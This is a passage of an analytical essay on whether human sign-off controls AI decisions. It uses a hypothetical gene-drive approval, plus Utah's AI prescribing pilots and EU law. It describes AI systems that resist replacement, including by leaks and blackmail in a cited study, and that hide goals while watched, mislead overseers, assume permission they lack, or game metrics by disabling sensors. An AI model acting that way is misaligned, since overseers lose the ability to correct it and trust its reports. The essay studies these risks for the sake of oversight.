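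Sign-off requires only that the AI stop when the overseer refuses. The AI can still decline to act after she approves. An overseer with bad intentions could then block good actions but could not force a well-meaning AI to carry out a harmful one.

### Whether an AI with bad values would comply

The same training is supposed to make a model compliant and give it good values, so if it failed at one, it may have failed at the other. Askell and colleagues try to guard against this by asking Claude to value oversight for its own sake, whether or not it accepts their reasons. If Claude's values turn out badly, they want any influence their document still has on it to promote safety. That is sensible, but the document may have little influence left in such a model.

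One reason for hope is that compliance may be easier to teach than human values. In *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, Zack M. Davis (2026) explains that alignment researchers have found the idea attractive because human values are complicated and specific, whereas "let yourself be steered by your creator" is short, and any alien that built an AI would want the same. But he writes that they have also considered it unnatural, because an agent that lets others change its preferences can expect to achieve less of what it currently prefers, and so has a reason to resist.

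The two failures may also tend to occur together. Askell and colleagues report that training a model in a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its conception of itself. Carlsmith gives the example of models that were trained on code with malicious backdoors and became bad in many other ways. One hypothesis is that a model learns from the code what sort of person would write it, and then behaves like that person. A model that picked up bad values in training may also have picked up the habits of someone who dodges supervision. If so, c would be lowest in the models where compliance matters most.

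Davis thinks the constitution offers Claude a bargain. It speaks of "asking" Claude to put safety first and lists what Anthropic will do in return. He considers this reasonable to try with a language model that already shares many human concepts and tends to cooperate, but says it would not work on an AI that wanted only paperclips. If he is right, the method produces compliance mainly in models whose values are already fairly good, so the bad-values row of the table has little support.

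He wants the constitution to put more weight on deference and to drop the permission to refuse work. He argues that people who aren't persuaded by Claude's objections should not want it to act on them. The researcher Max Harms goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, where he proposes training AI to defer to human control as its only objective, the design that *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* describes. Any other goal, including "make the world good", gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. A commenter in the discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong reports that acquaintances have a similar worry and prefer OpenAI's approach of training models to follow orders, because a model with no long-term goals has no greater good for which to subvert its overseers.

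Askell and colleagues reply that a fully obedient AI is only as good as the people at the top. One commenter on Davis's essay more bluntly predicts that presidents, generals and rich people will hold the controls and will not need anyone else. Another commenter answers that people are often generous when it requires little sacrifice.

Davis also sets out a case against his own position. If morality consisted of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each person independently had a 0.1 probability of getting each one wrong, the average person would get 90 right and only about one in 38,000 would get them all right. A model that learned the majority's answer to each question would do better than nearly everyone. Davis is not persuaded, because a model's good verbal moral reasoning may not continue to determine what it does as its developers add capabilities. The example also assumes independent errors,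 but people who grew up in the same society often make the same mistakes.

Much of this dispute is about whether an AI should follow instructions. Sign-off requires only that the AI not do what people have forbidden, and there is some evidence on how training affects whether it obeys such prohibitions.

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned language models on three sets of principles. The first described a virtuous agent in the tradition of Aristotle, with honesty and justice but also autonomy and a sense of its own worth. The second, based on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", described a subordinate agent that takes its goals from human authorities. The third was a generic list of helpful and harmless behaviour. For each set, a model criticised and rewrote its answers to difficult requests according to the principles, and the rewritten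 answers became training data. The researchers began with a small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated the main tests with larger ones.

They then measured attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI. They asked the models whether they would endorse each of 779 statements on topics such as gaining power or escaping monitoring. In 50 conversations, another model pressed the AI to give something up, such as computing resources or the ability to act without human approval. In 240 office scenarios, the AI read staff emails and learned of a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it or to require approval for its actions.

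The virtuous models resisted more than the subordinate ones in both the conversations and the office scenarios. The virtuous models also gave the riskiest answers on the statements, and more training on the virtuous principles made those answers riskier. The subordinate models gave the safest answers, but they were the most willing to help with harmful requests, such as those involving weapons or misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues think this is to be expected in principle, because an AI that complies against its own judgement is more likely to comply with people who want to misuse it.

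The study supports the view that training can change compliance, since the same base model became more or less willing to accept control depending on the principles it was trained on. It also shows that good values alone do not produce compliance. But it did not test the case that matters most here, a model that has acquired bad goals despite training and has also learned to accept refusals. A high resistance score does not always mean that a model broke the rules. In the office scenarios, the study counted arguing and asking for reconsideration as acting against the decision, along with leaks and blackmail. Askell and colleagues would allow a model to argue and ask for reconsideration, and so would an ordinary sign-off process. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test principles that combine accepting a stop with refusing harmful work, as Claude's constitution does.

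Deployed systems have not complied perfectly either. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission they had not been given. The same month, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company published a report on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. Such failures do not require an AI with different goals. An agent that too readily assumes it has permission also bypasses sign-off, so c in a real system has to account for misunderstandings as well as disobedience.

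### Whether anyone would notice

In the four-case argument, a model with bad values that supports oversight does no great harm, because safety "allows us to avert any disasters that would otherwise occur". But compliance only lets people stop the AI, so averting a disaster still depends on people knowing when to stop it.

This is a reasonable hope for a model that thousands of people use every day. Its developer can watch it for months, compare many cases and retrain it if something is wrong, and noticing late is still much better than not noticing. The minister, however, sees one proposal before it has had any effects, and by the time the effects are visible she can no longer undo them. An AI with different goals could obey the rule perfectly by writing her an attractive proposal, waiting for her signature and then releasing exactly the mosquitoes it said it would release.

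The inequality shows what is left for her. In a sign-off, s is the chance that she refuses a harmful proposal, and K is the chance that she refuses a good one times the gain G she forgoes. If she cannot tell them apart, she refuses both at the same rate, r, and the condition becomes

p × c × r × D > (1 − p) × r × G

The r cancels, so whether compliance helps the overseer depends only on whether actions of this kind are bad on average, allowing for AIs that would ignore her. If they are, a standing refusal does at least as well as deciding case by case, as it does whenever her approval is uninformed. Compliance makes her ban effective, which is useful, but it does not give her a reason to look at each proposal.

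Askell and colleagues could reply that supporting oversight, as they define it, includes honesty towards the people in charge. If an AI with different goals told the truth and volunteered whatever mattered, the minister could ask whether it expected her to regret the release, and its answer would make up for the judgement she lacks. But this is much more to expect of a badly motivated AI than waiting. It is also harder to check, because she can find out whether the AI released the mosquitoes without her signature, but cannot easily find out whether it left out a forecast.

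The same difficulty affects the plan to relax oversight later. Mowshowitz says the passage about expanding AI autonomy makes him "extremely nervous". An AI that does not deserve autonomy will be able to convince people that it does, and by then the decision will matter far more. People would have to approve the proposal to lift the rule, and in the bad case they could not assess it.

### A duty to explain as well as ask

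If the overseer does not understand the proposal, the AI could be made to teach her. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested this in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023). He proposed that capable AI systems ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as a sufficiently large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits before approving, so the AI might need to teach her the background and even quiz her. Schulman warned that the idea was "deeply flawed in its own ways".

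He imagined the limit as a leash that the model itself enforces. He thought this was feasible with the alignment techniques of the time and would be immediately useful against phishing, since people want an assistant to ask before it spends their money or hands over their passwords. The flaws he named were mostly social. People would press to remove the leash because it slows things down. Regulators might use it to protect jobs, as he said had happened with New York subway conductors, which would forfeit many of the benefits of AI.

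Schulman was describing a future in which people have stayed "on top of the alignment problem" and the strongest AIs basically do what people intend. He worried that economic competition would still lead people to hand the decisions to AI. The proposal assumes that the model will recognise which actions are consequential, since nothing outside it does. It also assumes that the model will ask for sign-off even when that is inconvenient, and that it will teach honestly, because it chooses the content of both the lesson and the quiz.

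A quiz can show that the minister has learned the AI's account, but not that the account is true. An AI with different goals could teach her a careful, consistent but misleading course in mosquito ecology, and she might pass it with full marks. An honestly mistaken AI would teach her its mistake. She would still be better able to say whether she accepts the risks it describes, and explaining the plan might expose an assumption she knows is wrong.

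In the mosquito example, the value of the sign-off depends heavily on which of these effects is larger. Suppose the lesson halves her approval of honest mistakes, from 30% to 15%, but a hostile AI uses it to raise her approval of harmful proposals from 90% to 100%. The first change adds 2.25 to the sign-off's value and the second subtracts 0.5, so the value rises from 0.31 to 2.06. If the lesson doesn't change her approval of honest mistakes, because she learns those mistakes along with everything else, the 0.5 loss lowers the value to −0.19.

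We could drop some of these assumptions if other people or software took over part of the job. A program outside the model could stop any payment above a set amount until someone approves it, so the AI would not need to be willing to ask. An independent expert could write the quiz, but they would have to know enough ecology to catch a false lesson, and nobody knows enough to do that for the gene drive.

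### Choosing when to ask

Asking about everything takes too much human time, so an AI that chooses when to ask would be useful if its choices did not come at the human's expense. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati look for conditions that ensure this in *The Oversight Game*. They take an existing agent, leave it unchanged and add a layer that governs when a human checks its work. At each step the agent proposes an action. The AI layer chooses "play" or "ask", and at the same moment the human chooses "trust" or "oversee":

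| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the human can step in only if the AI asks. They chose this rule to model settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the AI submitting voluntarily. In a sign-off, the AI has no "play" option and must wait for the overseer's approval. The game therefore models a looser arrangement, in which the AI decides which of its actions need a sign-off.

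Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which extra autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human. The first is that the game has a single shared score, and when either player changes its own behaviour, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as that score. The human's payoff then equals the shared score plus a private part that depends only on what the AI does. The second condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that this private part does not fall when the AI stops asking. Suppose the AI switches from asking to playing at one point and gains 2. The shared score has also risen by 2 and the human's private part has not fallen, so she gains at least 2.

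The proof is short and correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption. If an unapproved release gives the AI 2 units' worth of control over laboratories and leaves the minister 1,000 units worse off, the private part of her payoff must have fallen by 1,002. The assumption is then false, so the proof doesn't cover the AI that the minister is worried about.

Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as instructions for designers, who can satisfy them by giving both players the same reward. That reward subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The advantage of this design is that nobody needs to know what the underlying agent was trained to pursue. But somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and the layer has to have learned to pursue that reward. The minister could use this design if she already knew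 whether the release was unsafe.

The shared reward may also be only approximate. Suppose each player's reward at each step differs from a common one by at most κ, and γ measures how much the players value the future, with 1 meaning as much as the present. If the AI gains by playing instead of asking at one point, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this bound is 4, or 400 times κ, because small disagreements can add up over a long series of decisions.

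In their first experiment, an agent had learned efficient routes across a grid, and the researchers then put lava on them. The simulated human player could see the lava but did not know where the agent was going, and could only replace its move with a random safe one. After 2,500 rounds of training, accidents had fallen from about 15% to zero, and the two players had learned to use oversight near the lava and mostly not elsewhere. So an overseer can be useful without knowing the best action, as long as she recognises a bad one.

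The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with missing information, such as a request to place a trade without an amount. Language models played both the AI and the human. The setup guaranteed a safe next step whenever the AI asked and the human oversaw. The two models learned where to use oversight, but the experiment did not test whether oversight would work.

### An agent that expects the worst

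The AIs discussed so far comply because of training or rewards. Another approach is to build caution into how an agent makes decisions, so that it avoids disasters nobody has listed in advance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent of this kind. It keeps a set of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it observes more. To make a decision, it takes the models in order, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, β. It then picks the course of action whose worst result across those models is best.

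Here is how that might look for the mosquito release, with values on the paper's scale from 0 to 1:

| Possible world | Agent's belief | Value of release | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A deadlier mosquito moves in | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The wetlands collapse | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that averaged over the possible worlds would value the release at about 0.82 and go ahead. Cohen and Hutter's agent becomes more pessimistic as β rises. With β at 0.85, the most likely world covers enough of its beliefs by itself, and the agent releases the mosquitoes. With β at 0.95, it needs the first two worlds to cover enough of its beliefs, so it values the release at 0.1 and does nothing.

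A pessimistic agent would learn little on its own, so it can hand decisions to a mentor, who may be a human. At each step it draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it hands over a decision falls towards zero.

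Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, within broad limits on how hard the event is to detect. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or be able to recognise it.

The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Before the event, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the agent favour the real one. If β is high enough, the imaginary world stays among those the agent considers, and the worst case for causing the event is a reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else, or asks the mentor if everything else is also worth zero.

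The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the agent's initial belief in the twin. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.01 in the real world and 0.00001 in the twin, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep this bound at or below 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that first having the mentor make all the decisions for a long period could strengthen the agent's belief in the real world, making this requirement easier to meet.

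The guarantee requires an agent that actually chooses by this rule, has the true world among its models, and receives rewards that always stay above some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could carry out the calculation in a general setting, though they hope that practical approximations would keep some of the benefits. The theorem does not apply to a language model that has learned its goals from training, even if someone tells the model to be pessimistic.

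The theorem also applies to good outcomes. Ending malaria would be unprecedented, so a pessimistic enough agent would leave it to the mentor. Once the mentor has ordered one gene-drive release, a release is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer prevents the agent from ordering another. It could still protect against any consequence that has never happened before.

Unlike an overseer, the mentor chooses an action herself, and the theorem helps only if people can trust her not to cause the catastrophe. That is a fair assumption for many disasters, because they take a complicated sequence of steps that she would be unlikely to think of. A health minister acting on her own, for example, would probably order bed nets. In a sign-off, however, the AI searches among all possible actions and proposes one to her, which may be the kind of sequence she would never have thought of.

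Cohen and Hutter acknowledge the danger in systems where a human watches and intervenes. They write that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if people could trust her not to take those actions herself. If the pessimistic agent sent the minister a finished plan and treated her approval as the mentor's choice, the release would count as her action, and the theorem would not cover it.

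## Delay, records, responsibility and consent

Even if the minister knows too little about mosquitoes to judge the plan, her sign-off can still delay a release, show that she authorised it, leave a record, make her answerable for the decision and give consent. But most of these functions also depend on the AI.

### Waiting for news

Suppose the law forbids any gene-drive release until a year after the AI requests it. The minister can still approve the release next year, but she could never undo a release she approved today. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. The wait has option value only if she might learn something during the year that would change her answer.

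The news also has to come from a source the AI does not influence. A laboratory in another country might publish the results of its own cage trial, or an entomologist might read the plan and object. If the minister's only news is a monthly update from the AI, over the year she will learn only what the AI chooses to tell her.

In the mosquito example, good releases add 9.8 on average, honest mistakes subtract 15 and hostile proposals subtract 5, for a total of −10.2. Suppose a minister with no judgement of her own approves every proposal unless bad news arrives during a year's wait. If the wait exposes 70% of the honest mistakes and 20% of the hostile proposals, and never raises a false alarm, the loss from mistakes falls to 4.5 and the loss from hostile proposals to 4, for a total of +1.3. If the wait also cuts the value of a good release by a tenth, the total falls to 0.32, about what the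 minister's judgement was worth in the original example.

This is consistent with the proof that uninformed approval never helps, because the news makes her approval informed. False alarms can undo the gain. Gene drives have determined opponents, and if those opponents would produce alarming news about good and bad releases alike, she is as uninformed as before.

The 70% and 20% are invented, but there is a reason to expect a gap. An honestly mistaken AI has not chosen its error to be hard to find, and it may notice the error when new data come in and withdraw the proposal. An AI with different goals can choose a plan whose harm takes longer than a year to show. It can also ask for approval when any delay looks harmful.

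A waiting period fixed in advance gives some protection against that last tactic, because the minister doesn't have to work out whether the AI's deadline is real. But she also has to wait in a true emergency, so the rule suits a gene drive better than an outbreak response. In either case, the rule works only if the AI doesn't start early or somebody else can stop it from doing so.

### Showing who gave permission

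The laboratory that holds the mosquitoes cannot judge the forecasts either, but it can check that the minister, not an impostor or a deputy, approved this release at this site. This check does not rely on the AI if the laboratory confirms the approval directly with her office and the AI cannot sign in her name, but it depends on the AI's honesty if the AI carries the message between them.

Utah lets companies test AI that prescribes drugs, under agreements that set aside or adjust a particular rule for a limited time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant an agreement only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs it. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the office publishes it. Companies must also give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional.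 A pharmacist who receives an odd prescription can therefore find out whether the AI had permission to write it, without asking the AI.

Proof of authorisation catches a well-meaning AI that wrongly believes it has permission. OpenAI's agents made this mistake when they treated routine instructions as permission, and a system that demanded the permission itself before acting could have stopped them. But if the minister really did sign, the laboratory will carry out the release even if it is a bad one.

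An AI with different goals, or a hacker who takes control of the AI, can no longer go around the minister by forging an email or finding an official who is easier to persuade. But a hostile AI can still get a genuine signature by writing to the minister and persuading her.

A genuine signature can also make people less careful. A technician at the laboratory who has doubts about the release may assume that the minister's experts have dealt with them, while the minister assumes that the laboratory would speak up if something were wrong, so nobody resolves the doubts.

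### Records

If a deadlier mosquito moves in after the release, investigators will want to know what the AI forecast, what it left out and who agreed. A good record lets them compare the forecast with what happened and find the step that went wrong. This can improve the next proposal, although it can't bring back the old mosquito population.

For this purpose, the AI must not be the only author of the record. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable if people can check its success, compliance and important side effects with evidence from outside the model's own narrative. A log in which the AI explains its reasons is part of that narrative. Such a log helps investigators understand a well-meaning AI, but an AI with different goals would write its explanations with investigators in mind. Field counts of mosquitoes or the laboratory's own shipping records are more useful for checking such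 an AI.

When an AI makes many similar decisions, the records add up to a track record, and people can use that to decide how closely to watch it. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot of this kind with Nolla Health, a company based in New York whose AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and within about 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages:

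| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

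To move up a stage, the AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' judgement at least 95% of the time, no patient may suffer a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing. The AI must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that makes it block the case or pass it to a human, for example when the patient is pregnant. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full human review.

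The sign-off in stage 1 protects the first 100 patients and measures how well the AI prescribes. Patient 600 benefits from those measurements even though no physician reviews her prescription in advance. People who rely on a track record therefore don't have to be able to judge the AI's decisions, but somebody must have judged the earlier ones. Physicians can judge them for acne, and weekly check-ins with the patients show whether the treatment works.

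The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected in May to the design of Utah's prescribing pilots because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but whether it is a fault depends on what the review is for. Occasional review can measure how often an AI makes mistakes, but it does little for a patient who gets the wrong cream when nobody is checking.

### How much a good record proves

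Seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because if the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. With 500 patients, the same reasoning rules out rates above roughly 0.6%. That may be good enough for skin creams. In the mosquito example, acting is better than refusing only if the chance of a bad release is below about 1%. The minister would need about 300 releases without a disaster to show that in the same way.

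The agreement rate can also mislead. If physicians approve out of habit, as people tend to do after many harmless requests, a 95% agreement rate mostly reflects that habit. Utah's requirement for two independent physicians reduces this problem in stage 1, as long as neither relies on the other's judgment.

A record also applies only to the AI that produced it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* ties its evidence to one deployed system, including the model version, tools and permissions, and a change in any of these can invalidate it. Utah set a narrower limit in its agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI refills existing prescriptions. Originally, the AI could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 in each group of medications, so a good record with one group no longer counts for another.

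More data and better checks reduce all of these problems, but not the problem of an AI that behaves well because people are watching. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that an AI is reliable, a 9% chance that it makes a harmful error in one case out of 50, and a 1% chance that it has different goals and behaves perfectly while it expects physicians to check.

After 100 reviewed cases without a harmful error, the chance that the AI is error-prone falls from 9% to about 1.3%, and after 500 it is about four in a million. The chance that the AI has different goals rises slightly, to 1.1%, because the officials have almost ruled out that it is error-prone. If an AI with different goals revealed them in one of every 1,000 watched cases, 500 clean cases would lower that chance only to about 0.7%.

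This matters more if AI systems can tell when people are testing them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in a local news report, KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that Nolla had tried its system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. Those cases are good evidence about mistakes, but they would reveal little about an AI that treats test cases and patients differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in tests does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

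Random checks do better because the AI can't tell which actions will be checked, so it can't behave well only on those. If the physician checked a random 10% of prescriptions, an AI that wrote 22 harmful ones would have a 90% chance of having at least one checked. The physician would still have to recognise the harm, and some patients would already have used the cream. But an AI that tried to do a lot of damage through small actions would find it hard to avoid detection.

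In the minister's case, by contrast, an AI that is trying to bring about one particular mosquito release needs to misbehave only once. It could prescribe acne cream flawlessly for years before that, and even a review of every action would come after the mosquitoes had been released.

### The person who takes the blame

Every prescription in the Utah pilots goes out under the licence of a human physician, the "prescriber of record". In stage 1 of the acne pilot, physicians see each prescription before it goes out. In stage 2, a patient may be using the cream before anyone has looked at her case. The state's position is that a physician approves each refill, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. So the physician's name on a prescription may mean approval of a set of rules rather than of the treatment.

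Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator may absorb the blame for a failure in a complex automated system despite having only limited control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had left a troublesome filter in service for weeks, but an early front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

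Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

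Elish objects that accounts of what happened leave out the engineers and managers who set up the situation. The pilots and operators did make mistakes, and she does not deny it. She does not argue against automation either, and credits it with making air travel much safer. United States aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

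Not every operator ends up in this position. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, and around operators who seemed to have had a chance to prevent it.

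A minister who signed a gene-drive release would meet both conditions, because her signature would show that she could have said no, and if the release produced a worse malaria mosquito, it would be front-page news. Elish studies public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. But she argues that these perceptions can influence the law and discourage people who believe they were at fault from claiming their legal rights.

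### Whether liability makes for better decisions

Blame may be unfair and still useful if the prospect of it makes people decide better. The risk of losing her licence gives a physician a reason to look at the photographs properly, which helps because she can see what is wrong in them, whereas the minister has nothing comparable to look at.

Liability mostly changes how readily she signs. Suppose a good release brings her one unit of credit and a bad one brings ten units of blame. With a 2% chance that the release is bad, signing is worth 0.98 − 0.2 = +0.78 to her, so she signs, even though the country loses 10.2 on average. If the blame were 100 units, signing would be worth −1.02 to her and she would rightly refuse.

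Blame of 100 units works here because the ratio of her blame to her credit matches the ratio of the country's loss to its gain. If a bad release did the country only 100 units of harm, a release would be worth +7.8 on average, and the same blame would make her refuse when she ought to sign. So well-judged liability can push an uninformed overseer towards the better of two fixed answers, always signing or always refusing. It can't make her right about individual proposals, and the 2% she relies on may have come from the AI.

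Liability can do more if it also falls on someone who can improve the AI. The companies in Utah's pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI-related risks or insure themselves. They may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and patients keep their usual right to sue. This gives the companies a reason to find honest mistakes before patients do, and makes it less likely that the prescriber of record will take all the blame.

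It also gives them a reason to look for hidden goals, though these are harder to find. The AI may not care who is held responsible, and an AI with different goals might benefit from a signature that leads investigators to the minister first.

### What European law asks of overseers

People who hold an overseer responsible could at least make sure that she has some control. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act tries to do this for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loan applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which Crootof and colleagues would call a corrective role.

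Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer without thinking. How far these requirements go depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

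Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border uses are exempt. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

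Most of these requirements concern an overseer who can judge the system's output if she has good tools and training. That is realistic for a recruiter who can read the same applications as the software, but less so for forecasts that no scientist can check. The article gives no instructions for that case beyond a general appeal to what is appropriate and proportionate. It also deals mainly with faults and misuse. Awareness of automation bias guards against people's tendency to trust machines too much, so it would help only a little against an AI that argues for approval and tries to win their trust.

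These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. As of late 2026, companies therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

### Consent

A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking wrongs her, even if the operation goes well. Many people feel the same about an AI that would remove a species of mosquito from a country without asking. On this view, a human decision has a value that the earlier formula leaves out. Voters can remove the minister, a court can review what she did, and she can be made to explain it publicly, whereas nobody chose the AI. Her decision has this value only if the AI will stop when she says no.

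One objection is that consent means nothing without understanding. Someone who signs a contract in a language she can't read has hardly agreed to its terms. If the minister signs because the AI's message is confident and she has nothing to check it against, it is hard to see what her signature adds beyond the fact that a human signed.

But people often consent to things they don't understand, and patients are the clearest example. Someone who needs a heart operation usually can't judge the surgeon's technique, but she can understand what the operation is for, how likely she is to die from it and what will probably happen if she refuses. Most people would accept consent based on that understanding as real. She relies on someone else to tell her how large the risk is, so a lot depends on whether she has good reason to believe them.

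Her reasons go well beyond the surgeon's manner. A board can take away his licence, and he has a history with other patients. Colleagues in the operating room would notice if he did something strange. She can ask another surgeon who has nothing to gain, and her family can sue. She also has a fair idea of what surgeons want, including the money that leads some doctors to treat too much. None of this requires her to know any surgery, and most of it existed before she met him.

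The minister has very little of this with her AI, and people are only beginning to build it. They may also disagree about who should be involved, as they did in Utah. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses physicians, objected that the state had gone ahead with an AI refill programme without consulting it. The board was also worried that patients might stay on outdated drugs for months or years, and it recommended suspending the programme immediately.

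The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told KSL that board members took part in developing the acne pilot. Patients give informed consent before the AI scans their faces, can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and can stop using the cream.

People who live near a gene-drive release could not opt out in this way. The minister signs on their behalf, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating those who grant authority and those who bear the consequences as one group. They want the people affected to have their own channels for notice, objection and remedy. Public hearings before a release could provide notice and a chance to object, but a remedy is harder to imagine because nobody can recall the mosquitoes.

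An honest mistake by the AI does not necessarily cancel the minister's consent. A patient whose surgeon sincerely underestimated a risk still agreed to the operation, especially if he told her that his estimate might be wrong. But if the AI hid a forecast to get the minister's signature, she agreed only to the release it described, which was not the real one. Consent requires the AI to be honest, and an AI with different goals could in principle be honest.

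The lie undermines her consent more easily than her legal authority. The laboratory would have acted properly in relying on her signature, and the release would have been lawful at the time, even if investigators later discovered the lie.

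## What is left without judgement or trust

In the hardest version of her problem, the health minister can't check the AI's forecasts, and her only evidence that it is honest is its own message. Her approval is then uninformed, so requiring it can't work better than the better of two simpler policies, letting the AI decide or always refusing. But she can still rule out releases or limit how much damage one could do, and she may be able to find a check that is independent of the AI.

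### Refusing without reading

An overseer who can't tell good releases from bad ones should refuse whenever the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. In the mosquito example, the expected loss is 20 and the expected gain is 9.8, so she should refuse every time. She can issue one standing refusal instead of reviewing each proposal.

A blanket ban is better than refusing case by case, because it leaves a persuasive AI no individual decision to influence. The AI gains nothing by waiting until the reviewer is tired or malaria deaths are in the headlines. But someone other than the AI has to decide whether a proposal falls under the ban. If the AI decides what counts as a gene drive, an AI with different goals could submit the same insects as a "population management programme". A laboratory can settle whether the insects carry a gene drive by reading their DNA, which requires no judgement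 about ecology.

Out of 100 such proposals, 98 would have been good, so the ban gives up gains of 980, mostly children saved from malaria, to avoid losses of 2,000. It also stays in place when the AI gets better. If the chance of a bad release fell from 2% to 0.5%, letting the AI act would bring an expected gain of 9.95 − 5 = +4.95 per proposal, which the ban would give up. To learn of the improvement, the minister would need a track record, which is hard to build for an action that nobody can undo.

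### Approving only what she understands

A softer rule is to refuse whatever she doesn't understand and decide the rest on its merits. But this also rejects actions that are good for reasons that are very hard to find. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and an AI that has learned from far more data than any person could read may find many such actions. If she turns them all down, she loses much of the benefit of a capable AI and may fall behind a rival who accepts them.

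She could relax the rule to also accept kinds of action that have worked before, whether or not she knows why. She would then depend on being able to tell whether they had worked. If a company rewards an AI for keeping intruders out of its network and measures this by the attacks its sensors detect, the AI can get a perfect score by disabling the sensors. Similarly, a ministry that judged mosquito releases by its field surveys would reward an AI for releasing mosquitoes where nobody does surveys.

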